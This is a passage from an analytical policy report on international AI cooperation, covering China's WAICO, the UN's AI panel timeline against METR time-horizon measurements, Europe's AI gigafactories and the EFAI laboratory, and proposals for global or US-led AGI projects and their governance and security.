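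The agreement establishing WAICO commits it to promoting international cooperation and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists more specific aims: harmonising technical standards, helping different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

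A member can do all of this without pooling its compute, opening a laboratory to inspectors or delaying a model. Of these activities, support for open-source AI comes closest to AI development. Chinese companies already publish the weights of many of their models, so WAICO could help poorer countries run them. Those countries would get useful technology, but no say in how Chinese companies train the next model. Kratsios's offer of American AI exports has the same limitation.

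The organisation's two main organs are a Council of member states, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, the European standards bodies' office in China.

The agreement takes effect after only three countries have ratified it. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, thinks this could cause trouble because of how the Council votes. At least two thirds of the members must attend, and if they fail to reach consensus, two thirds of those present and voting can decide.

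With 29 members, 20 would have to attend, and if all of them voted, 14 could pass a decision. Magliveras gives the number as 13, which is one too few unless somebody abstains. With three members, two could hold a meeting and take a decision together. The first countries to ratify could therefore settle the Council's procedures before most signatories join, so China has an obvious interest in ratifying early.

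### Why it was quick

The organisation was helped by having a willing host in China, which proposed it, offered Shanghai as its seat and promoted it abroad. President Xi Jinping took part in a summit of Pacific leaders in November 2025 as China sought support for the plan, and by June 2026 the government was stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). No single government both wanted the UN's Panel this much and could organise everything itself.

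China also did not have to satisfy the United States, the European Union or anyone else who might have insisted on changes, because governments that disliked WAICO could stay out. The low ratification threshold similarly prevents hesitant countries from holding up the rest, as it did for Intelsat.

Finally, signing gave a government access to China's plans for AI cooperation and a seat on the Council, and WAICO's stated functions require no difficult sacrifice in return. WAICO's speed is good evidence that one powerful sponsor can found an AI organisation in a year when members have to give up little. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly the same countries would agree to share the cost of a frontier model, or of how China would react if they asked for control over one.

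WAICO is only partly a rival to the UN. Guterres attended the signing, and the agreement endorses the purposes of the UN Charter. Kazakhstan signed WAICO's agreement and, two months later, the Finnish and Norwegian call. But if WAICO's technical standards spread, China will gain influence without negotiating with the countries most likely to object.

### The UN's timetable against AI progress

The UN appointed its scientific panel about 27 and a half months after announcing its advisory body. Measurements by the research organisation METR show how the abilities of frontier models changed in that time. METR gives AI systems software tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds on 50% of attempts.

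GPT-4, the leading model in October 2023, had a time horizon of about five minutes. GPT-5.2, the best model METR had measured by the time the Panel was appointed, had a time horizon of about 6.6 hours, roughly 79 times as long. That is 6.3 doublings, or one about every 4.4 months. The table divides the growth among the UN's stages as if the pace had been steady.

| Step at the UN | Date | Months since the last step | Growth in time horizon |
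|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory body announced | 26 October 2023 | – | – |
| Global Digital Compact adopted | 22 September 2024 | 11 | 5.6 times |
| Panel's terms of reference adopted | 26 August 2025 | 11 | 5.8 times |
| Panel's members appointed | 12 February 2026 | 5½ | 2.4 times |

These numbers are rough. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, and its range for GPT-5.2 was a little over 3 hours to about 17. Even the bottom of that range would be a fortyfold increase. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, and a model that can program for hours may still be poor at other things.

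The Panel only has to keep up with research on the models, which is easier than improving at this rate itself, and its September brief suggests that it can. The delay would matter much more to a developer. If a joint project had set its budget and technical goals when the Assembly adopted the Compact, its rivals' time horizon would have grown almost fourteenfold by the day it appointed its staff.

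A determined group of founders that already knew what it wanted could go faster than the UN did by skipping the report, which took the advisory body most of the first eleven months to write. But the group would have to settle questions about money, votes and model weights that the Panel's negotiators never faced. WAICO avoided those questions and still took almost a year, long enough for the time horizon to grow about sixfold at the same pace.

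### Can the UN act faster in an emergency?

A defender of the UN could reply that these were ordinary years, and that governments act much faster when they are frightened. The Suez crisis of 1956 is a good example. After Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, British and French vetoes kept the Security Council from acting. On 4 November the General Assembly gave the secretary-general 48 hours to plan an international force, and it approved a UN command the next day. The UN had never run such a force before, but the first soldiers reached Egypt on 15 November, eleven days after the Assembly's request. Ten countries eventually supplied about 6,000 troops.

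However, countries such as Canada, India and Norway lent the UN existing units, which were already trained and had their own officers and equipment. No government has a spare frontier AI laboratory to lend, though the United States or China could in principle take over a company's laboratory and put it under international management.

The great powers also allowed the force to go ahead. The United States wanted the fighting to stop and put heavy financial pressure on Britain, and the Soviet Union did not oppose the force. The Assembly got around two vetoes, but it had the support of the strongest country. An AGI project that the United States opposed would not have that support.

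The force also depended on its host's consent. In May 1967 Egypt asked it to leave, the secretary-general agreed, and war broke out less than three weeks later. An international laboratory would face a similar danger if the country housing its data centres withdrew its consent.

A serious AI disaster could still change what governments accept, and the UN could probably respond quickly with inspectors, technical experts and other resources that its members can lend. The Hugging Face attack was a small test of this. Within months the Panel had published a warning and 20 countries had asked the UN to explore a new institution, though only to explore it, and the institution would inspect AI rather than build it.

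## Europe's attempt to share AI computing and a research lab

European governments have gone further than the UN and begun to pool money and computing power for developing AI. The European Union is asking companies to build as many as seven large data centres with public support, and on 2 December 2026 seven EU countries launched a joint research laboratory. Both projects grew out of the idea of a "CERN for AI". Construction of the data centres has not started and the laboratory has no director yet, but it is probably the closest any group of governments has come to developing advanced AI together.

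### From a research council to data centres

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool Europe's resources as CERN does. Later that year, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues developed the idea into a proposal in *CERN for AI*, a paper for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels.

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen applied the CERN comparison to a different project, InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. The plan included a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. She called this partnership with companies "akin to a CERN for AI", according to European Interest's *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI*. But CERN's members own its accelerators and decide together what to build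 next, whereas private consortia would own most of the gigafactories and sell time on them.

In the same announcement, the European Commission (2025) repeated its promise of a research council. It has since started RAISE, a separate scheme in which companies and foundations lend scientists AI models, computing power and software. CERN itself is using the scheme to build a large physics model with the French company Mistral, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*.

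### What the Centre for Future Generations proposed

CFG wanted a single institution with its own researchers and computers. It would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Most researchers would work at one central site, and the computers would be at one to five others.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) added a plan for governing the lab. Each member country would have a seat on a board, with votes partly weighted by investment, as in Intelsat. The board would appoint the director and approve major steps, such as scaling up a promising system, but leave daily decisions to the staff. The think tank worried that governments with more control over spending would favour projects that helped their own industries. It also wanted Britain, Switzerland and Canada as founding members, because all three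 have strong AI researchers and could help pay.

Petropoulos and colleagues rejected a new treaty organisation because it would take too long to set up. They preferred a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that can combine public and private money. Their example was EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers and started work ten months after the Commission proposed it. But EuroHPC was slower to hire staff, and auditors found it had only 36 in 2023.

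The EU has instead divided the work between the gigafactories and the new laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI).

| | CFG's proposal | Gigafactories | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | €30–35 billion over three years | About €30 billion, two thirds of it private | Over €1 billion in cash, computing and services |
| Computing | Its own data centres | Up to seven sites with at least 75,000 or 100,000 processors each | 100 million processor-hours a year, under consideration |
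| Control | A board of member states | The companies and other partners that build each site | A company owned by a consortium of states |
| Countries | EU members, Britain, Switzerland, Canada and others | 18 EU members buying computing time | Seven EU members at first |
| Aim | Trustworthy general-purpose AI | Computing for companies, scientists and governments | New methods beyond today's language models |

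### The gigafactories fall behind

The Commission expected four or five groups to be interested in building gigafactories but heard from 77, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). It had hoped to choose the winners in late 2025, but did not invite bids until 30 July 2026. By then it wanted seven sites. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that four would start with at least 25,000 advanced processors and grow to 75,000. The other three would start with at least 40,000 and grow to 100,000 or more.

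The EU and national governments would contribute up to €10 billion. Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* describes this as half of what the Commission first intended. Governments would pay by promising to buy computing time. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) says that only about €1 billion of the EU's own share is firm. This covers the first phase, in which four sites can receive €100 million each and three can receive €200 million each. The other €4 billion of the EU's share depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and has not been agreed by its members.

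Bidders originally had until 12 November. In October EuroHPC, which is running the competition, moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). In November it gave bidders for the smaller sites until 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budgets, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bidders for the larger sites now have until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

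Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the November delay "very regrettable" but said governments had asked for it to arrange funding and contracts. She hoped the projects could start within a year. Winners will have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to begin operating. If they sign in November 2027, the first gigafactory could open as late as May 2029, more than four years after von der Leyen announced the plan. The Commission had been aiming for mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). It could still meet that date if it picks the winners early in 2027 as planned.

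Even then, the largest sites may not look very large. Juijn and colleagues noted in 2024 that Elon Musk's company xAI had just started using a cluster of 100,000 AI chips. A gigafactory will have better chips than that cluster, but so will its competitors.

Some potential bidders doubt that they would find enough customers. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports industry complaints that very few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The critics also object to a requirement to split capacity equally between training and running models, because they estimate that 70% of demand is for running them. A senior Commission official replied that demand already saturates Europe's existing public AI computers, according to Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*. Both claims could be true, since a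 queue for subsidised computers does not show how many customers would pay the full price. In December, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos had left a bid led by the builder Hochtief (Presse Augsburg's *Bericht*).

These delays weaken CFG's argument that the right legal form would make a joint project fast. The gigafactories needed no new treaty, and EuroHPC, which CFG had cited as an example of speed, was running the competition. They are late mainly because 18 governments and dozens of companies have to agree on who will pay. Even if an AGI coalition didn't need 18 parliaments to ratify a treaty, it could still have to wait for them to approve the money.

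### How the new laboratory works

The founders of EFAI are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, working with the European Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The countries are setting up a European digital infrastructure consortium, a legal form that lets three or more EU members run a digital project together. The consortium will pool computing time on their public machines with time the EU provides, and other countries will be able to join.

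The consortium will own a non-profit company that will run the laboratory. According to Libnanews, the company will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time between them. A committee of scientists and entrepreneurs, serving in a personal capacity, will help choose the management, the first research topics and the rules for sharing the public computers.

EFAI's members would give computing time to a single management that decides how to use it, whereas the members of Europa and ITER each managed their own part of the machine. Contributions would still be in kind, but this causes fewer problems with processors than with reactor parts. However, a large experiment needs many processors in the same place, and the founders have not announced which sites will supply the time or how much each country will give.

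The laboratory will also work on different problems from most AI companies. Its planned topics include models of the physical world, which predict, for example, how a scene will change after somebody moves an object. It also plans to develop new ways for machines to learn, better simulations, and tools that speed up scientific research. The founders chose work that needs more resources than a university team has but would take too long to become profitable for many investors. They plan to begin operations in the second quarter of 2027.

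### The laboratory's money and computing power

The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged €800 million of this over five years. The founding partners include the American chip maker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. According to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, they will provide part of their contribution as computing time and help from engineers.

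Nobody has announced how much of the private money will be cash, which matters a great deal for hiring. If half were cash, it would give the laboratory €80 million a year to spend. That could pay for several hundred researchers at ordinary European salaries, but leading AI companies have offered top researchers millions of dollars in shares, according to Juijn and colleagues.

The seven governments are also considering providing 100 million processor-hours a year for five years. A year has 8,760 hours, so this equals

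100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400

processors running all year without a break. The larger gigafactories are supposed to have at least 100,000 each, about nine times as many. Europe's most powerful public AI centre already has about 25,000.

The amount of training this allows depends on the processors. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs very roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second when training a large model. At that rate, 100 million hours would provide about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is close to the size of the largest single training runs in 2025, when Belfield was writing. The laboratory could train one model of that size a year if it did nothing else, or perhaps several with newer chips, but it will have to share the hours among many projects.

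Most of CFG's budget, which looks at least thirty times as large as EFAI's, was for data centres. The rest was €5 billion to €10 billion over three years, or about €1.7 billion to €3.3 billion a year. EFAI has about €200 million a year if its first phase lasts five years, and that includes some computing. The four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which is equivalent to spending EFAI's whole €1 billion about every 14 hours.

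### Is it new money?

In *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, Warso (2026) argues that the Commission tends to announce large totals made up of money it has already committed. In April 2026, for instance, it celebrated €1 billion in funding calls for AI, mostly from two existing programmes. In 2018 it had set a goal of investing at least that much in AI every year, largely from the same programmes.

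Warso makes a similar criticism of the €200 billion announced in Paris. The Commission assembled its €50 billion share from existing programmes, probably with some money from national governments. Private investors pledged the other €150 billion over five years, on condition that Europe simplified its rules. Warso suspects that much of this money would have come anyway, since venture capital for European AI companies was already rising, from just over $10 billion in 2024 to about $17.5 billion in 2025.

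Part of this criticism probably applies to EFAI too. The governments would mostly reserve time on public computers, which could leave less for other scientists. AMD also has a commercial reason to get leading researchers used to its chips, since most of these researchers use Nvidia's.

But moving existing resources can still be useful. Warso accepts that the Commission cannot create new money midway through a seven-year budget and that shifting funds towards AI is not meaningless. A joint laboratory is supposed to concentrate resources that countries would otherwise spread thinly. The announced total matters less than whether one team gets enough computing power to try something that no university could.

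### The case for a small bet

EFAI's defenders can argue that Europe would waste its money trying to copy what American companies already do well. *Frontier AI initiative*, a paper from the think tank CFG, supported an earlier version of the plan from France, Germany and the Commission. It argued that a non-profit laboratory could take risks on new methods because it would not have to keep releasing products to satisfy investors, and that private companies could take over and develop the ideas that worked. Petropoulos and colleagues also pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a strong model with fairly modest resources, as evidence that the richest developer does not always win.

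This is a sensible use of €1 billion. Seven governments cannot outspend the American companies with that sum, but they might find a better method that the companies have overlooked. Failure would also cost each country little.

The bet has two problems. First, researchers usually have to test a new method on a large scale to know whether it beats existing ones, and in its 2024 report, CFG blamed Europe's weakness mainly on a lack of scale. CFG also cited an estimate that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. Second, the founders favour open science. If the laboratory publishes a breakthrough, American and Chinese companies with far more computing power could be the first to exploit it. That would be good for science but do less for European independence, one of the project's aims.

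Von der Leyen told the December summit in Paris that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). EFAI did not need either country's consent to start. But one of the laboratory's founding partners is an American chip maker, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories. The US government could still hold back both projects by restricting chip exports.

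### What to look for by 2028

If EFAI opens on time, it will do so almost three years after von der Leyen promised it. That is faster than CERN, whose convention alone took almost five years to come into force. But CFG expected the earlier version to launch in the first quarter of 2026, more than a year before EFAI is due to open. The laboratory still has to set up two legal entities, choose its leaders and reserve its computing time.

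By the end of 2028 the laboratory will have been open at most 21 months, too short a time to judge its science with much confidence. Its early decisions will be more informative. It would be a good sign if well-known researchers left AI companies to work there, if most of the promised computing hours were available on a few large machines, and if the managers stopped weak projects even if a member government liked them. The best result would be a new method that leading companies adopted, or a model of the physical world that beat theirs using similar computing power.

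Joint laboratories would look less promising if EFAI were still arguing about its rules in 2028, or if each country's share of the projects began to match its share of the computing time. Slow hiring would also be a bad sign, though it might only mean that the pay was too low. The EU's next budget will show whether governments want to continue. If they are satisfied with the results but still don't provide more money, the same countries would be unlikely to fund a much more expensive AGI project.

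A different European project will test whether public support can produce a large language model. In June 2026 the Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The fairest comparison will be with the best free models available at its release, many of which will probably be Chinese. If the model is only a few months behind them, Europe will have a usable alternative when a foreign supplier cuts it off, but governments will have little reason to use a model that is years behind, except for languages that other developers neglect.

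EFAI will be the first real evidence of how quickly several governments can hire AI researchers, share computers and agree on how to use them. But neither project can settle whether an international body could build AGI. EFAI could do excellent research without ever training a frontier model, and it could fail just because €1 billion was too little.

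## Plans for a global or US-led AGI project

Europe's new laboratory will look for better methods and does not aim to build AGI, but several researchers have proposed joint projects to build it. Their plans differ mainly in how much power the leading country would have to give up. They range from a single global laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI, which would require the most, to an American project that allies help pay for, which would require the least.

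### A single project for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed giving one international laboratory the sole right to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. This limit was strict even in 2023, since GPT-4 had taken about twenty times as many. Companies could still make narrow systems, such as ones that read medical scans.

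The consortium would deliberately go slowly. It would first try to match existing models using designs it could prove safe, and would build more capable models only once that had worked. If it could not prove a design safe, it would stop and wait for new ideas. Its first products would probably be scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and all members would share them.

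Hausenloy and colleagues expect AI systems that people can understand and limit to be less capable and less profitable than unrestricted ones, so a laboratory this careful would lose to a careless one unless it had a monopoly. They also worry that a model could become dangerous during training, in which case testing the finished model would be too late. *Taking control* (2023), a related proposal, adds that a global cap on compute would let the consortium study how to control powerful AI without getting drawn into a race.

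A monopoly would also remove the problem that ITER and Ariane 6 faced. If nobody else may build AGI, a joint project can spend years arguing about its rules without falling behind, but the whole plan then depends on the ban on other projects.

### Getting everyone to stop

The consortium offers most to countries that have no chance of building AGI themselves. They would gain some influence over the technology and a share of its benefits. The United States and China would have to give up programmes that might build AGI first, and would get mainly safety in return.

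Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave political feasibility aside. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries could first ban large training runs at home and later turn these bans into a treaty. Like the Soviet plan of 1946, this would require the leading country to give up its advantage before it had much assurance about its rivals.

They also cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers of those chemicals had a safer one to sell instead, but nobody has a safe substitute for frontier AI, and the consortium's main job would be to invent one.

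Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, would start with the ban and leave the project until much later. Under the treaty they drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the ban could last for decades. The conditions they suggest for lifting it include a globally monitored AI project that proceeds cautiously, strong controls on misuse, and years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

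Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody made other countries comply, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. A lasting halt would therefore need almost every government to take part. They expect most governments to follow the United States and China, and propose sanctions, and stronger measures if necessary, against any that tried to build superintelligence anyway.

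Finke doubts that many governments would work hard to create a global project, because it could become powerful compared with any one of them. A badly written condition for ending the halt could also give one country a veto. If the halt could end only after the United States joined the project, for example, the United States could prolong the halt by staying out.

### Checking that nobody cheats

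The consultants behind the 1946 atomic plan realised that a monopoly makes cheating easy to define. With AGI, any large training run outside the project would break the treaty, though finding such a run is much harder than defining the violation.

Hausenloy and colleagues thought countries would need no new monitoring at home, because cloud companies already track how much computing their customers use. They overlooked companies and governments that train models in their own data centres.

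The later treaty draft is much stricter, and would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Police and intelligence agencies would have to find the chips that companies had already bought, using sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then need continuous physical access, at least at first.

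Even perfect control of chips would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power. The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and leaves those below 10<sup>22</sup> unmonitored, a hundredfold difference. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate the gap would close in

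log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

After that, an unmonitored run could produce a model the treaty had originally banned. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some AI research as well. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, and that governments could monitor them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower programmes.

Very few governments would accept this today, and the treaty's drafters acknowledge that the political will does not exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A frightening accident might speed things up, but the verification system would still take time to build, and that would become harder as chips spread around the world.

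### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The plan William MacAskill wrote for Forethought starts with nine countries. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share sensitive intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the chip industry. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make China more likely to join later. Taiwan could still buy shares under the name Chinese Taipei.

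The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. This would make AGI arrive sooner, but MacAskill thinks a large lead would justify that because the project could then slow down at dangerous moments.

Members would need the project's approval to train models with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations outside it, and would have to show that these models could not automate much AI research. Non-members that respected the same limit would get cheap access to some of the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

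MacAskill wants a monopoly too, but his project could start without China and pressure other countries afterwards. If China refused, the race would continue, though the project would probably have a larger lead than an American company has now.

The small membership is mostly a concession to the United States, but Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also defends it on principle. The paper argues that the first AGI project might become a world government in practice, so the most important thing is to keep one person from controlling it. Moving from a dictator to a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million. The nine founders have about 760 million people, and including the rest of the world would multiply that by only about eleven.

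More than 90% of people live in the excluded countries, and they have little reason to accept that calculation. MacAskill himself calls the restricted membership unrepresentative and unjust, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to keep one country from making every decision.

### Who could decide what

The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. The plan reserves 10% for all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be for sale in stages. Companies and individuals could buy shares, but only countries could vote.

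Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. The table shows how this works if countries hold all the shares and the eight allies split their 15% equally.

| Who supports a major decision | Votes | Founders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | Fails |
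| All nine founders | 67% | 9 | Passes |
| The United States and five other founders | 61.4% | 6 | Needs 5.3% more from other countries |
| The United States, four other founders and every other country | 92.5% | 5 | Fails |

The United States can block any major decision, and so can any four of the other founders. New Zealand has the same weight as Germany in the founders' vote. Countries outside the founding group cannot block a decision that all nine founders support, because they hold at most 33% of the votes and would need just over a third to block one.

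The founders' vote is much more important than it looks. If companies bought the whole 23%, or nobody did, countries would hold only 77% of the shares. The United States would then have

52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%

of the votes, enough for a two-thirds majority by itself. (It would have about 78% if the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carried no votes either, which the plan leaves unclear.) Only the founders' vote would still restrain it. Yet the draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's plan leaves that rule out, probably by mistake. Under the draft, the United States could in this case amend the treaty alone.

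The list of major decisions includes the choice of contractor, the principles the AI must follow, the deployment of a model, the release of its weights and changes to the treaty, but not the start of a new training run. It also does not clearly cover using an unreleased model for AI research inside the project, which might be how the project got from AGI to superintelligence. A two-thirds majority would have to approve a general policy on scaling up safely, so the allies' influence over these steps would depend on how detailed that policy was.

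Most other countries would have very little influence. A small country would receive about 0.03% of the shares for free, and even India would receive only about 1%. A country would need more than 1% of the investment to join the board.

### Why the United States might join

MacAskill offers the United States five main benefits:

- allies would share the cost;
- foreign researchers would be more willing to help;
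- talented Americans might prefer a joint project to a purely national one, and accept stricter security;
- the project would secure its supply of chips;
- the other members would help prevent anyone from gaining too much power.

Sharing the cost has limited appeal for the US government. Suppose a training run costs $1 trillion. The 10% reserved for countries in good standing raises no money, so investors in the other 90% must cover the full cost. The United States would pay 52/90 of it, or about $578 billion, and the eight allies about $167 billion. The US government would give up 48% of the profits to save 42% of the cost. Private investors currently pay for American AI, so the government would take on a huge expense that it can now avoid.

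The supply of chips gives the United States a better reason to work with allies, because American companies rely on factories and machines abroad. But Forethought points out that the United States might eventually own enough chips to develop AGI, or make more of them at home. The allies would then have much less to offer, so they would do better to negotiate early.

MacAskill says allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China instead, close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. Another threat would be to start a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI". Some countries might even threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war.

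Most of these threats would be hard to believe from close allies. Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and Belfield doubts that they could replace American protection or that Britain or France would do so. Leicht warns that the United States could also make separate deals with the countries it needed most. MacAskill replies that the threats need not be very credible because the allies would be asking for little. This is reasonable for the voting rules, since the United States keeps control of most decisions, but less convincing for shared kill switches, which could shut down the most valuable project in the world.

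He also thinks that if American leaders expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, they would make larger sacrifices, and frightened allies might do things that seem unthinkable today. But the same expectation would make winning alone more attractive. A government that foresaw decisive power within a year or two might speed up its own programme instead of sharing it. In the earlier example, a leader accepted a 52% share only when it thought that racing was much more dangerous than joining. American leaders would therefore share a project only if they feared losing control of AI as well as expecting it to become powerful.

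MacAskill thinks they are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet. He has also become less sure that an international project is desirable. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, another copy of the plan, he explains that he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly mild and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve the alignment problem.

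### Would it keep its word?

The United States might accept the limits while it needed allied chips and money, then ignore them once it had AGI. Members would have to replace this interim plan within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, so the United States would still have its majority when AGI arrived. Forethought's earlier paper on the original Intelsat left open whether anyone could enforce such limits against a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

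MacAskill proposes giving the allies some physical control. The project would encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless six of the founders agreed. He suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, which in practice would divide the key that unlocks the weights.

A simple version divides a secret among three people so that any two can recover it. Suppose the secret is 7. Someone picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x, and gives each person one of the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Two people can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. One person learns nothing about the secret, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six shares out of nine, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

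The mathematics works, but it protects the weights only while they are stored. To run a model, a data centre has to unlock the weights and load them onto its chips. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, and the contractor would probably be American. If the US government seized a data centre that was running the model, it might be able to copy the weights without asking anyone for a key.

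The kill switches are supposed to deter the United States from taking over. Leaders of every founding country would have access to them, so even one small member could apparently stop the project, although it takes four members to block a decision. MacAskill concedes in a footnote that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". In a milder version he mentions, each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The United States would keep its own chips, which would make this version easier for it to accept but less effective at stopping a US takeover.

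Spreading the data centres across several countries could also slow training. Belfield mentions an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the computing was spread out. Larger models and newer methods may give different results, but a delay of that size could eliminate much of the project's expected lead.

### Belfield's partnership and the F-35

Belfield's plan requires less from the United States. The US government, democratic allies and leading companies would form a partnership to train frontier models. The United States would make the decisions, while the others could comment, negotiate terms before joining and leave if unhappy. He still ranked this project last for feasibility.

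He compares it to the F-35 fighter, which the American company Lockheed Martin builds with subcontractors in several allied countries. Allies joined in three tiers, based on how much they paid. A country's tier affected how much technology it received, which contracts its companies could bid for and how early it got its aircraft. The programme is a useful precedent because it shows that allies will pay for an advanced military technology that the United States controls. It also became notorious for delays and cost overruns, which would do more damage in a race against AI companies.

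The partnership would start with a pilot. Governments would promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, since companies would already have ordered the current one, and use them to train a single frontier model. If that went well, they would build a larger data centre for the next model, and so on every year or two. CERN added new accelerators in a similar way. No government would have to commit all the money at the start.

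Under Belfield's plan, chip makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership, but competitors would not be banned. Companies could join and share the profits, or work with smaller models and older chips. He thinks this would be easier than nationalising them, which would cost trillions of dollars at market prices or provoke a long legal fight. But Nvidia's largest customers would have to wait behind a government project for the best chips, and they would probably lobby hard against it.

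Belfield argues that the allies would still restrain the United States. A government would find it harder to plan a secret training run or a surprise attack with AI if it had to persuade several partners first, and this might reassure China. The partners could also withdraw if they disliked what the project was doing. However, he would put the data centres in the United States, so allies that withdrew would leave behind the machines they had helped pay for, and possibly the model. An export order like the one in June 2026 could also shut them out.

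### Staff, spies and stolen weights

Under all three plans, the project would have to protect its model weights from foreign governments while employing people from several countries. Hausenloy and colleagues want to house theirs at one of the most secure sites in the world, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its computers would not be connected to the internet. Researchers would know only what they needed for their own work, accept monitoring of their private lives and risk prison for revealing secrets.

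The United States hid the nature of its wartime atomic bomb project even though about 130,000 people worked on it, but it failed to keep out Soviet spies such as Klaus Fuchs. Belfield notes that Fuchs was a German refugee with British citizenship, and that several Americans also spied for the Soviets. Employing only Americans would have kept out Fuchs but not the American spies.

AI companies have their own security problems. Belfield describes RAND's five-level security scale. In 2024 no company had reached level three, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. Stopping a determined government from stealing model weights takes level four or five. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to prevent such theft without government help. A joint project with government security might therefore protect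 its weights better than a company does, though it would probably be less secure than a purely national project.

Strict security would make it harder to hire people. Staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones, disclose their finances and drug use, and ask permission to attend conferences abroad. Belfield expects rules like these to slow research and drive some people away. Many leading AI researchers might also fail a test based on nationality or family ties, whatever their loyalties.

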